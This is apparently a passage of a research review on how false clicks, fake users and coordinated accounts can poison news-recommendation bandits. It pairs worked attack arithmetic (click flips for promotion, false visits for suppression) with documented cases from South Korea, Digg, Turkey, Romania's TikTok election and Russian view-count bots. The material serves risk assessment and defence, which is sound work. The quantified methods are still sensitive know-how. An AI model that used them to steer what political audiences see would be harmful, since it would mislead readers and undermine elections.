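They then picked three target contexts from the later visits: the most common one, one in the middle and the rarest. In each, the target was the article the bandit ranked last. They solved the problem with rewards allowed to be between 0 and 1, then rounded the result to clicks and non-clicks. They tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and kept the one that flipped the fewest rewards while still putting the target article first. The attack succeeded in all three contexts.

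| Target context | Times it appears in later visits | Rewards flipped | Share of the 8,000 visits | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | 50.4% |

Rounding does not guarantee the smallest number of flips, so slightly fewer might have worked. Every flip changed a non-click on the target article into a click, and none changed the rivals' records. This makes sense where clicks are rare, because raising one article puts it ahead of all 19 rivals at once, while lowering the rivals would require separate edits to each.

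An editor would find the edits more noticeable than the percentages suggest. Ma and colleagues reported ratios of magnitudes of 0.572, 0.189 and 0.275 for the three attacks. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this ratio is the square root of flips divided by original clicks, and all three values imply that the 8,000 visits contained 251 clicks. The 82 flips would therefore have increased the clicks in the whole log by a third, all on one article. If Yahoo showed the 20 articles about equally often, each had around 400 showings, and the target article's click rate would have risen by about 20 percentage points in a log where the average was 3.1%. Anybody looking at that article's statistics would notice. The nine flips in the middle case would have added only about two points, which could pass for ordinary variation.

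The number of flips also depends on the size of the log. At that morning's average rate of traffic, 8,000 visits take about six minutes. If the number of flips grows in proportion to the log, as it does for A and B, the 82 flips would become about 2,500 over the full three hours. This estimate is rough because OFUL's bonus also shrinks as the log grows.

The published visit counts are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues give 243,667 visits for the whole period and 163,667 for the part after the first 8,000, but subtracting 8,000 from the total leaves 235,667. Ma repeats both numbers in the dissertation, so it is unclear whether one is a misprint or 72,000 visits were dropped from the test. This uncertainty concerns only the spillover figures, which the researchers measured on the later visits, because the flip counts come from the first 8,000.

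### Aiming at one political group

Spillover is the share of all readers whose recommended article changes because of an attack aimed at one group. In the first Yahoo attack, the target context accounted for 3.4% of later visits, but the recommendation changed for 54% of all later visits, or about 15 other visits for every targeted one. Total spillover was much smaller in the middle case, but the target context was so much rarer that the attack changed more than 100 recommendations for every targeted visit.

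Those counts somewhat overstate the inaccuracy, because they treat a reader as a bystander unless all six context numbers match the target's. A real political audience would cover a range of contexts, so it would include some of those bystanders.

Since the flips changed only the target article's rewards, that article must have been involved in every switch, presumably replacing another article in nearly all of them. So the first attack promoted it to about half of Yahoo's readers. The attack on the rarest context promoted the same article and flipped some of the same records, so the test is closer to two independent cases than to three. This overlap probably explains why the two attacks had such similar spillover.

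Much of the spillover probably comes from Yahoo's coarse description of readers, which included a constant shared by everyone. In simulations with 2, 20 and 200 numbers per context, median spillover was 43.5%, 9.0% and 3.5% respectively. Changing the number of articles made no consistent difference. A current system that describes readers in much more detail may therefore allow narrower attacks than Yahoo's did, which would give a defender less to notice.

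An attack that affects more readers than a party has supporters must also affect people outside the party. If supporters make up 30% of a site's readers and an attack changes the article for 54% of readers, at least 44% of those affected are not supporters. A spillover of 7.5% implies no such limit, because the affected readers could all be supporters or include none. Yahoo's data contain no political labels, so the actual share of supporters among them in 2009 is unknown.

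On a site with one bandit per segment, who sees the promoted article depends on who is in the segment. Suppose the same party's supporters make up 60% of a segment that holds a tenth of all readers. Taking over the top slot there would reach only a fifth of the party's supporters, and 40% of the readers it reached would not be supporters.

Ma and colleagues targeted a single context and left sets of contexts to future work. For a small set, they suggest repeating the constraint for each context. Adding constraints can never reduce the smallest total change needed, so steering a political group that spans many contexts should require at least as large a change as steering its most difficult member. The Yahoo result shows that a small number of altered clicks can redirect a news bandit for one kind of reader, but it assumes that the intruder knows the algorithm and has the complete log, and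 that the bandit does not keep learning after the edit. It therefore does not estimate what an outsider would need on a present-day site.

### Tests on news data since then

Later researchers have usually tested related attacks with either news articles or false feedback, seldom both. In May 2026, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, a paper on corrupting the human preference data used to train language models, still cited only Ma and colleagues and Garcelon and colleagues for reward poisoning of linear contextual bandits.

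The most recent test using data from real news readers changed headlines, not clicks. *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used MIND-small, a public collection of news clicks from November 2019. Language models rewrote the headlines of 300 articles, and the study measured how far each article rose in a catalogue of 42,416 for 50,000 combinations of reader and reading history. The recommenders matched headlines and categories to past reading and were not bandits. The study averaged rank gain over all readers, so an article that climbed steeply for one party's supporters and not at all for anyone else could score the same as one that climbed slightly for everyone.

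Telikani and Gandomi attacked contextual bandits using news text, but their experiment had no readers. Their Disin dataset contains 12,600 fake and 12,600 real articles, each converted into 300 numbers. In every round the bandit chose from nine real articles and one fake one, and earned a reward of 1 for picking the fake. In effect the bandit was learning to spot fake news, so a successful attack would make it pick a real article. That result would not show how an attack changes what a political audience sees.

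Later work on false feedback studies attacks closer to what outsiders can carry out, but it has moved away from news. Zeng and colleagues tested fake-data injection on film ratings and described its extension to contextual bandits as open. *Beyond Reward Suppression*, a follow-up by Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), is the most relevant to promotion. It covers sites that start a bandit from an existing log, where an attacker can add records before launch but do nothing afterwards. Earlier attacks mostly made every rival look bad. The follow-up proves that when the target's average reward is close to the minimum, the most efficient attack must use a substantial share of its false records to give the target positive feedback, and that this share is two thirds in the limiting case.

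Click rates of a few percent are close to the minimum of zero, so this result seems relevant to news. However, it implies that many false records are needed. The paper shows that their number grows more slowly than the number of visits, in proportion to $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ for $K$ articles and $T$ records in total, genuine and false. With 20 articles, 100,000 records and the usual noise setting for clicks ($\sigma = 0.5$), the main term of the formula is about 32,000, so roughly a third of the records would be false.

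This is far above the 2.1 false clicks per 100 showings that keep B ahead of A, because the attacker is trying to guarantee the result on every later visit without adding more false records, starting from a log with very few genuine ones. The false records also have to overcome an exploration bonus about ten times as large as the one in the LinUCB example. A defender should check how a real site explores before applying either figure to it.

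Outside bandit research, *IndirectAD* (2025) is the closest work to group targeting with fake accounts. Its attacker adds fake users with purchase or click histories, without knowing the recommender's algorithm or having all of its training data. The paper measures success by the hit rate within a target group of users. It did not test the fake accounts against a full set of anti-abuse checks.

None of these tests divides readers by politics, so they don't measure how false clicks affect a political audience. A publisher could measure this more easily than an outside researcher by adding invented clicks to a copy of its own log, retraining the bandit offline, and counting how many readers in each segment would see a different top article. If it has asked a sample of those readers which party they support, it can estimate what share of each party's supporters the change would reach.

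## How false feedback suppresses articles on a system that keeps learning

A live news bandit keeps learning after someone tampers with its data. If the tampering falsely promotes an article, the site shows it to many genuine readers, and their responses soon correct the error. The bandit may never correct a false demotion, because the site stops showing the article and so collects no more responses to it.

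### How an article drops out of sight

In the earlier example, a segment's readers had clicked on article A 60 times in 1,000 showings and on article B 40 times in 1,000, and the site always showed the article with the higher click rate. Lifting B above A took 22 false clicks. An attacker could instead lower A's click rate with visits that the site counts as showings of A but that never end in a click.

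1. After 1,000 such visits, A has 60 clicks in 2,000 showings. Its estimated click rate has fallen from 6% to 3%, although real readers like it as much as before.
2. The site compares A's 3% with B's 4% and gives the slot to B.
3. Later readers in the segment see B. About 4% of them click, so B's estimate stays close to its true value.
4. Nobody sees A, so nothing new enters its record. The estimate stays at 3% long after the false visits have stopped.

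The ranking depends only on the difference between the two click rates, so lowering A has the same effect as lifting B. Lowering A just below B takes 501 false visits, but the example uses 1,000 because a short run of bad luck for B could otherwise bring A back. Lifting B takes only 22 at first, but keeping it in front takes another 2.1 false clicks for every 100 genuine showings, while a lowered A needs no more false visits. After about 46,000 more showings, the two methods have used the same number of false visits, and from then on lowering A takes fewer.

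The number of rivals also matters when an attacker uses suppression to promote B, because the attacker has to lower every article ranked above it. To hide A, the attacker only has to lower A, and the next article in line takes the slot.

Random exploration corrects the mistake slowly. If the site shows a random article from a pool of 20 on a tenth of visits, A appears on one visit in 200. Readers still click on it 6% of the time, so A's estimated click rate climbs back to 4% after 1,000 showings, which takes 200,000 visits from the segment.

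### Why lowering rivals became the standard attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked two context-free bandits while they were learning, epsilon-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound), a relative of LinUCB. The attacker intercepts rewards and changes them before they reach the bandit. In one of the paper's examples, news-site readers from "a particular political base" always see articles chosen to reinforce or convert their opinions.

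This attacker wants to change the rewards as little as possible. Lowering the rivals' rewards requires a change only when the site shows a rival, which happens less and less often as the attack succeeds. Raising the target's rewards would require a change each time the site shows the target, which would soon be almost every visit. Jun and colleagues proved that when the attacker lowers the rivals' rewards, the total change grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. Researchers call this growth sublinear, meaning slower than the number of visits, so the average change per visit shrinks towards zero.

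In a simulation with two options, the attack made epsilon-greedy choose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB chose the worse option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. When the better option's average reward was 1 point higher than the worse option's, subtracting 1.2 from each of the better option's rewards worked, but subtracting 0.8 did not.

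These results depend on two assumptions that may not hold on a news site. The first is that the attacker can change a reward by any amount, so a single enormous negative reward can suppress a rival article, whereas a click log contains nothing below 0. The second is that the bandit explores less and less. The simulated epsilon-greedy bandit was expected to make only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds, but a site that keeps exploring on a tenth of visits would make about 1,000. On such a site, the attacker would have to keep changing rewards at a steady rate, and the total change would no longer be sublinear in the number of rounds.

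Garcelon and colleagues extended reward attacks to contextual bandits. They tested the attack that replaces rivals' rewards with noise around zero, and another that lowers those rewards only as far as seems necessary. They ran both against four algorithms, using joke ratings and film ratings, with a million rounds per run. On average, the algorithms chose the target in 94% of rounds on the jokes and 95% on the films. Individual results ranged from 78% to almost 100%. Without an attack, no algorithm chose the target in more than about 3% of rounds. Exp4, one of the four, belongs to a family of algorithms designed for rewards that change arbitrarily, but it still chose the target more than 93% of the time.

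The attack makes the system choose the target for every kind of reader, so on a news site it would push an article to everybody rather than to a particular political audience. It also requires the target to have some appeal in every context. If nobody in a group wants to read the target, a rival article whose reward is lowered to zero still ties with it.

### Misleading a ranking with a few hundred fake users

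*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) showed that fake users can do lasting damage without altering any genuine response. The paper studied online shops, where customers read a list from the top and often leave before reaching the bottom. Many people read a news home page the same way, so a demoted article loses readers even if it stays on the page.

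The proof uses two products. Real customers look only at the top position, where they always click on the better product and click on the worse one half the time. Fake users withhold clicks from the better product and click on the worse one. Once the better product's score is low enough, UCB puts the worse one on top for all the remaining customers and loses an average of half a click per visit.

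The withheld clicks are essential to the proof. If fake users only clicked on the worse product, UCB would show it, collect genuine responses and soon correct the overestimate. Withholding clicks from the better product makes UCB underestimate it and hide it from users, so the algorithm doesn't collect the genuine responses it needs to correct the error. This is the same asymmetry as between raising the estimate for B and lowering the estimate for A.

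The example uses $4(\log T)^2$ fake users for $T$ visits. The table compares this with the 2.1 false clicks per 100 showings that keep a lifted B ahead of A. The two cases have different click rates, so the comparison holds only for how fast the two counts grow.

| Visits | Keeping B lifted | Fake users in the two-product proof | Fake users as a share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 191 | 19% |
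| 100,000 | 2,128 | 530 | 0.5% |
| 10,000,000 | about 213,000 | 1,039 | 0.01% |

Below about 18,000 visits, the sublinear attack in this table needs more false feedback than the other, so sublinear growth does not always keep the total small.

Golrezaei and colleagues also simulated a less artificial case, with ten products, click rates between 2% and 30%, and customers who looked at the top four positions. About 20,000 of the two million users (1%) were fake, and they promoted the products that ranked sixth and seventh in real appeal. The UCB-based ranking quickly settled on an order with those two products in the top four and kept losing clicks until the end of the simulation. This shows that the failure can occur outside one contrived example. However, there were roughly 24 times as many fake users as the formula from the proof would give, so the simulation doesn't show that a few hundred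 would be enough at realistic click rates. The same researchers designed ranking algorithms that withstand such users.

### How long suppression lasts

UCB, unlike LinUCB with a fixed $\alpha$, eventually gives every article another chance. An article with $N$ records receives the bonus

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

in round $t$, where $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are. If the site stops showing the article, $N$ stays fixed while $t$ grows, so the bonus rises until the article wins the slot again. But the logarithm grows so slowly that this can take an extremely long time.

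The suppression lemma of Zeng and colleagues guarantees this under certain conditions. Suppose a rival's estimated reward is below the target's by a margin of $3\sigma\delta_0$, plus an allowance for error in the target's own estimate. Then, with high probability, UCB will not choose the rival again before round $e^{N\delta_0^2}$, where $N$ is the rival's number of records. Doubling $N$ squares this bound. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$, a rival with 200 records stays hidden until about round 3,000, and one with 400 records stays hidden until nearly round nine million.

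For this to work, the rival needs enough genuine and false records combined for the waiting time to cover the period that matters. The lowest reward a false record can carry must be well below the target's average, or no number of false records will create the margin. The bandit must accept false records as genuine, and it must receive genuine feedback only on the options it chooses. Zeng and colleagues also prove a looser version of the result for any algorithm that rarely returns to an option that looks inferior, such as Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy with fading exploration.

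A test of the attack used ten films and made the least popular one the target. Rewards were drawn from each film's average in a set of yes-or-no ratings. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. Once the attack on a rival film had begun, UCB never chose that rival again. Capping the size of each batch of false records did not change the result.

The same false records added at random times left the target at 0.02%. The popular films had probably collected too much genuine feedback by then for the false records to outweigh. An auditor therefore can't judge a site's exposure well from the number of false records without also knowing how much genuine feedback each article had when they were added.

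### From films to segments of news readers

On a site that runs a separate bandit for each reader segment, the lemma can apply to each segment separately. False records could then hide an article from a segment of politically like-minded readers, but hiding it from a second segment would take another set of false records.

The lemma's guarantee is much weaker at news click rates. The margin in the film test was 0.3, so even the least popular film must have had an average above 0.3. If readers click on the target article 4% of the time, a rival's click rate can be at most 4 percentage points lower. Keeping one rival hidden until round 100,000 would then take about 16,000 records about it. Hiding 19 rivals would take about 308,000 records, roughly three times the number of rounds.

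News sites may still be vulnerable, because this protection comes from an unusually large bonus. At the usual noise setting for clicks ($\sigma = 0.5$), UCB in round 100,000 adds 16 percentage points to an article with 1,000 records. A site with a bonus that size would show its articles almost evenly and make little use of readers' clicks. A publisher would probably choose a smaller bonus to make better use of them, but this also makes suppression easier. In the example with A and B, where the site added no bonus, 1,000 false visits were enough to suppress an article.

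Onet's bandits use Thompson sampling. When Zeng and colleagues simulated an attack on this algorithm, fewer than 18 false records on average made it choose the target in 99.99% of a million rounds. That number does not carry over to clicks, because at the test's settings the paper's guarantee holds only if false rewards can go below about −10.6, and the lowest reward in a click log is 0. The simulated rewards were also far less noisy than clicks.

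Onet's window of recent feedback also limits how long suppression lasts. Once the false visits drop out of the window, the article has little or no record left, so Thompson sampling should treat it much like a new article and start showing it again. The suppression should not last much longer than the window unless the false visits continue.

Genuine feedback from outside the slot can also help a suppressed article recover. Zeng and colleagues note that if this feedback keeps arriving in proportion to traffic, the attacker may need to add false records in proportion to traffic too. News articles can get such feedback, unlike films in a simulation, because readers also reach them through search engines, newsletters and editors' placements. But the site has to pass those responses to the bandit. Onet calculates rewards separately for each position on the site, so a reader who opens a suppressed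 article elsewhere may not help it recover.

### Settings that resist cheap attacks

Some bandits resist sublinear attacks without any special defence. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies systems that describe each article by a list of numbers and learn one set of weights for all articles. In these systems, false feedback on one article also changes the predictions for others, which sometimes defeats the attack.

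Their example has three articles, with the descriptions $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$. With rewards scaled to plausible click rates, readers click on them 10%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the attacker wants to promote the first. The second and third descriptions add up to $(0,4)$, which is four times the first. Because predictions are linear, the predicted click rates of those two articles must also add up to four times that of the first, or 40%. Lowering the prediction for one therefore raises it for the other, and whatever the attacker does to their rewards, at least one stays at 20% or more, above the first article's 10%.

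The attacker could escape this only by falsifying the target's own rewards as well. Because a successful attack shows the target on nearly every visit, the total falsification would then grow in proportion to traffic. Wang and colleagues give an exact test for whether an attack can succeed in a given setting with total falsification that grows more slowly than traffic. They also prove that ordinary LinUCB resists all such attacks in settings where the test rules them out.

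Few of the news systems described so far would have this protection. Bandits that learn separately about each article, with or without context, lack it because an attacker can lower each rival article's estimated reward independently. These include the standard form of LinUCB at Yahoo, the New York Times bandit that Coenen described in 2019 and Onet's segmented bandits. Yahoo's hybrid version shares some coefficients between articles, but the theorem does not directly cover a mixture of shared and separate weights. It is also unclear how common resistant settings are, because Wang and colleagues redrew their simulated settings until they had ones an attacker could exploit.

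Random choice offers a publisher less reliable protection against manipulation. Garcelon and colleagues tested an interceptor who alters the reader's context instead of the reward, with 30% of the options as acceptable targets. On artificial data, the attack raised the share of rounds in which LinUCB chose a target from 29% to 99%, but for Thompson sampling, which chooses partly at random, the share rose only from 27% to 31%. On the joke and film ratings, however, Thompson sampling chose a target in 97% and 99% of rounds. Results for the reward attacks were also mixed. Thompson sampling produced the lowest single result, the 78% on joke ratings, but under the other version of the attack it chose the target more often than LinUCB did.

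### Articles that live for hours

All these theorems concern a fixed set of options and a long series of visits. On a news site the options change all day, and most articles lose their audience within a day or two. The relevant number of visits is therefore how many the site gets during an article's life, which depends on the site's size. Yahoo's test traffic in 2009 brought 100,000 visits in about 75 minutes, a rate of nearly two million a day. One segment of a local newspaper's readers might not make 100,000 visits before the article is old.

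Promoting an article by suppressing its competitors takes many more false visits when new articles keep arriving. The site has no record for a new article, so it shows it to some readers to find out how well it does. If the new article is more appealing than the target, the manipulator has to suppress it too. Suppose that ten such articles enter a segment's pool each day and each takes 1,000 false visits to suppress. The manipulator then needs 10,000 false visits every day, so the total grows linearly with time, rather than sublinearly as it does for a fixed pool.

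To hide an article, the manipulator has to lower only that article's record, and new articles help by competing for the slot. The article also has to stay hidden only while it is news. In the example with random exploration, A would need 200,000 visits to recover, and its readers may have lost interest by then. A new article is especially vulnerable because it has little genuine feedback. In the LinUCB example with the tax report, 34 views in a row without a click were enough to hide the candidate profile from politics readers.

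None of these studies tested suppression on a changing pool of news articles, so the size of the difference is unknown. Based on the arithmetic, though, a publisher should probably assess the risks of promotion and suppression separately, because rapid turnover makes it harder to keep an article in front of a political audience but also gives the site less time to notice that it has stopped showing one.

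## Documented manipulation of ranking signals on news and social platforms

The attacks described so far come from proofs, simulations, stored data and small tests. A limited search of research papers and news reports found no public case of anyone poisoning a news site's contextual bandit for political ends. Ma and colleagues ran their Yahoo attack on a stored log, not on the live site. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (2022) is also a research experiment, in which the attack promotes one article by altering the text of others that readers have viewed.

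The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because such an attack would be hard to see from outside. A personalised home page has no public version, so readers who never see an article have no reason to think the site has hidden it from them. Its author would notice only poor traffic. Within a day or two the site has replaced both the article and the ranking, and the click log that might explain what happened is private. For a case to become public, the publisher would have to find the false clicks, work out that their purpose was political, and choose to tell the public, including its advertisers, that part of its audience was fake.

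Most manipulation that becomes public involves signals anyone can see, such as comment votes, trending topics and view counts. These signals can affect a news ranking in different ways.

| False signal | What it changes directly | Effect on a bandit that learns only from clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Click on an article the site has shown | The article's record | Raises its estimated click rate |
| Showing that ends without a click | The article's record | Lowers its estimated click rate |
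| View that adds to a public counter | The number displayed beside the item | None, unless the site also ranks by that number |
| Vote on a comment | The order of the comments | None directly |
| Comment or post containing a hashtag | The apparent popularity of a topic | None directly |
| Vote to bury a story | The story's position on that site | None, unless the site counts the vote as a reward |

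A signal with no direct effect on ranking can still matter if it leads real people to click. But a higher count does not prove that a site changed its recommendations, so each case needs separate evidence that the ranking changed.

### Votes on comments in South Korea

The best-measured case took place in the comments under news articles in South Korea, where most people who read news online do so on portals that carry articles from many publishers. A popular blogger with the screen name "Druking" secretly founded a company to run illegitimate political campaigns online. According to *Disinformation Spillover* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), his team sided with the Democratic Party during the 2017 presidential election and turned against the government in 2018. The scandal centred on Naver, the country's largest portal, though the paper does not name the portal that supplied its data.

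The portal ranked comments by upvotes minus downvotes. It verified new users by phone and allowed each account one vote per comment. Druking's team got around these limits by obtaining thousands of legitimately created accounts and voting with them through a program called KingCrab.

Lee and colleagues studied one political article, published on the morning of 17 January 2018, which drew 39,827 reader comments within 24 hours. Druking's roughly 2,300 accounts wrote none of these comments but voted on them about 1.2 million times, or about 520 times per account. The average reader in the study cast about 20 votes a day.

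The figure of 1.2 million votes is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Lee and colleagues count only 953,578 votes from all users on the 3,775 comments that reached the top 1,000 at some point, which were the comments readers were most likely to see. Druking's accounts cast 32% of the upvotes and 21% of the downvotes on these comments, or about 278,000 votes (29% of the total). The rest of the 1.2 million may have gone to lower-ranked comments, or the portal may not have counted them.

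The team's votes changed the order of the comments. It promoted 998 comments and voted down 247. Of the final top ten, it had promoted six and voted down four. Each account had one vote per comment, so the team could shift a comment's total by at most about 2,300 votes. That was not always enough to outweigh genuine readers, but it could decide the order of comments with close totals. Lee and colleagues found that the top two comments would have swapped places if the team had voted the other way on both.

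Timing also made the false votes more effective. They picked up two hours after publication, while positions were still changing quickly, and the order settled after about five hours. Only a quarter of the article's readers had arrived by then, so most saw an order that was more or less fixed.

Everyone who opened the article saw the comments in the same order, so the team was not aiming at one political group. The votes may have changed what people clicked on next, but they did not directly change which articles the portal recommended. Lee and colleagues compared 17,335 readers of the article with 3,868 readers of 34 very similar articles whose comments the team had left alone. They scored the prominence of the promoted comments by adding up $1/\text{rank}$ for each and subtracting the same sum for the comments the team had voted down. A promoted comment in first place adds 1 to the score,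 and one in tenth place adds 0.1.

Each extra point on this score was associated with 0.33 more news pages per reader per hour, and the effect was strongest in the first three hours. Political news gained more than sport or entertainment. The shift towards anti-government articles was tiny, at 0.007 pages per hour for each point. The score settled at about 3.5, so the gap between anti-government and pro-government articles would have widened by one article per reader about every 41 hours.

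That last estimate is only a little over twice its standard error. Estimating the effect of prominence also relies largely on comparing early and late visitors, because readers who arrived at the same moment saw the same comments. These two groups may differ in ways that the statistical controls miss. If the effect is real, though, it matters for any site that learns from clicks, because the later clicks came from genuine readers and would stay in the click log even after fake accounts were removed.

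In 2020, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence for Kim Dong-won, known as Druking. In 2021, it upheld a two-year sentence for Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor and ally of the president at the time, for conspiring with Druking. The offence was obstructing the portals' business, so prosecutors did not have to show that the votes changed what anyone read or the result of an election.

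Shortly before the June 2025 presidential election, the investigative outlet Newstapa reported that a right-wing group called Rhee Park School had organised people to post comments supporting the conservative candidate under news articles, and police opened an investigation. Druking's team had instead automated votes on other people's comments, and neither practice is the same as faking clicks on articles.

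### Buried stories and invented trends

Digg's users submitted links to articles and voted them up or "buried" them, and the votes helped decide which stories reached the front page. In August 2010, AlterNet, a left-leaning news site, accused a conservative group called the Digg Patriots of working together to bury stories. According to AlterNet, nearly a hundred members coordinated through a mailing list and could bury more than 90% of certain users' submissions within three hours.

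The group's members were organised readers, not bots, and they used Digg's own bury button. A buried story lost its place for all users, whatever their politics. AlterNet's evidence came from the group's own messages, which can show that members intended to bury stories. Only Digg's vote records could show how many of those stories would otherwise have reached the front page. Digg dropped the bury button in a redesign later that month.

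Twitter published a list of trending phrases for each country, so researchers could directly observe changes in its ranking in Turkey. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how networks of accounts posted the same phrase at the same time and then deleted the posts, which Twitter's ranking still counted. The researchers identified more than 19,000 fake trends and 108,000 accounts, some of them stolen from real users. Nearly half of the top daily trends in Turkey were fabricated. The fake trends included political slogans and advertisements.

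The list ranked phrases rather than articles, and its audience was a whole country, but a bandit can have a very similar weakness. If a site bans a fake account but leaves that account's clicks in the article's record, the clicks continue to influence the ranking.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

Polls put the independent candidate Călin Georgescu below 1% four weeks before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, and won the round with almost 23%. The Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result on 6 December, relying partly on findings by Romania's intelligence services (Albert 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*).

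The fullest description of the method is *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), by VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online. It describes a campaign that posted huge numbers of comments and videos containing chosen hashtags and keywords so that TikTok's recommender would treat the candidate as an emerging trend. The false signal was mostly comments, many of them placed under popular posts, including those of rival candidates.

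Romanian intelligence counted nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts that became especially active in the two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and done very little until 11 November. TikTok separately reported a network of 27,199 fake accounts, but said that they mainly promoted a party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians, and promoted Georgescu only "to a lesser extent". VIGINUM does not say how far the two networks overlap, so adding the totals could count some accounts twice.

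Some of the participants were probably real supporters. Organisers distributed instructions through Telegram and Discord groups, and TikTok told the Romanian authorities that "coordinated volunteers" had taken part. TikTok therefore had the same difficulty telling genuine interest from coordinated activity as a news site whose readers arrive from a party newsletter.

The campaign also used influencers to reach real audiences. More than 100 influencers, with over eight million active followers combined, accepted payment to describe an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. According to VIGINUM, the influencers did not realise what they were taking part in. Romania's interior ministry says the videos and their hashtags reached ninth among TikTok's worldwide trends.

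Georgescu's followers and views tripled between 10 and 24 November, and the main hashtag with his name drew 73.2 million views in a week. *Undermining democracy* (2024), by BROD, an observatory of Bulgarian and Romanian digital media, puts the total at over 100 million views in two months. These numbers include both views that the false comments generated and views from people curious about a candidate rising in the polls. Separating the two would require rerunning TikTok's recommender without the false comments, and only TikTok has the data for that.

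VIGINUM is confident that the comments manipulated the recommender, but its account of events on TikTok relies mainly on declassified notes, press investigations and analyses by other organisations. It also cautions that overexposure alone cannot explain a vote. It says the campaign reached people who normally watched videos on other subjects. That suggests the campaign was trying to reach as many Romanians as possible rather than steer one political group.

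The official inquiry could establish whether the recommendations changed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) announced an investigation under this law into coordinated manipulation and automated exploitation of TikTok's recommender, and into TikTok's handling of political advertising. The Commission can ask for access to the algorithms, and the evidence may still exist because the Commission had already ordered TikTok on 5 December to preserve data relevant to electoral risks.

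Almost two years later the inquiry was still open. Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, had urged the Commission to publish the results. In October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Romanian journalists that the Commission was asking TikTok for a lot of evidence and that the inquiry now also covered other European elections. TikTok risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

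In a separate decision in November 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the same law, according to EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. That decision concerns how the feed itself draws users into harmful material and does not settle whether anyone falsified signals in the Romanian election.

Criminal proceedings have not established whether the campaign affected TikTok's recommender either. The main suspected sponsor is Bogdan Peșchir, who gave at least $381,000 to pro-Georgescu influencers through TikTok's donation system in the month before the vote, according to Romanian intelligence. The investigative outlet VSquare reports that prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery, but accounts differ on whether they have formally done so. VSquare also reports that the six charges against Georgescu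 do not concern the TikTok campaign. Bribery charges would depend on who received money, so even a conviction might not prove an effect on the recommender.

Suspect accounts were active again before the rerun in May 2025. In five weeks of monitoring, Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based group that monitors elections, identified 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties (*323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*). The media-freedom group BFMI and the media-monitoring company Sensika (2025) describe artificially boosted engagement around elections in Bulgaria and Kosovo as well. Both reports add to the evidence that political campaigns use inauthentic accounts, but a count of accounts cannot show how much TikTok's recommendations changed.

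### Inflated views before the 2026 midterms

On 16 October 2026, three weeks before the US midterm elections, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. AI-generated videos of actors and musicians such as Robert De Niro and Cher attacking Democrats had begun to appear on X in early September. Scores of other clips falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption and other misconduct, according to the extracts in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). According to Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg attributed the operation to Matryoshka, a state-backed Russian campaign, and said the inflated counts created an "illusion of popularity".

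The falsified signal here is a public view count, so it can mislead anyone who reads it, including a journalist deciding whether a rumour has spread widely enough to report. Neither summary of the investigation includes the number of bots or false views, or a claim that X recommended the clips to more people because of them. The attribution to Russia comes from Bloomberg's reporting, not a court finding.

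On a news site, the same bots might help or harm the article they were meant to promote. If the bots opened the article directly, it would rise in a list of the most-read articles, but the visits would not affect a bandit that counts only clicks on its own recommendations. If they instead loaded the home page and clicked on nothing, the bandit would lower its estimate of the article's click rate, as it did for article A in the earlier example.

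Some systems rank stories partly by click volume. Aftenposten's score before personalisation counted recent clicks separately from the click rate, so a burst of false clicks would have raised the score even if the click rate had stayed the same. A publisher can check whether it is exposed to this kind of manipulation by listing every counter on its site and tracing which rankings use each one, including rankings that editors consult when placing stories by hand.

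### Changes from inside

Owners and staff can change what people see without falsifying any feedback. The largest documented case is Meta's policy of reducing the prominence of news and political content on Facebook between 2021 and 2024. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations, which had drawn nearly 7.9 billion reactions, along with posts from 21 pages unrelated to news. Comparing the two groups helps separate a change aimed at news from a general fall in activity on Facebook. Reactions measure visibility only indirectly, because people may react less to posts that Facebook shows them just as often.

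Meta had announced that it would show less political content, so this was not a secret manipulation, and it applied to news in general. Still, it shows that an insider has far more reach than fake accounts. The networks in Romania needed tens of thousands of accounts to try to influence one recommender for a few weeks, while Facebook's change in ranking policy affected news organisations for years.

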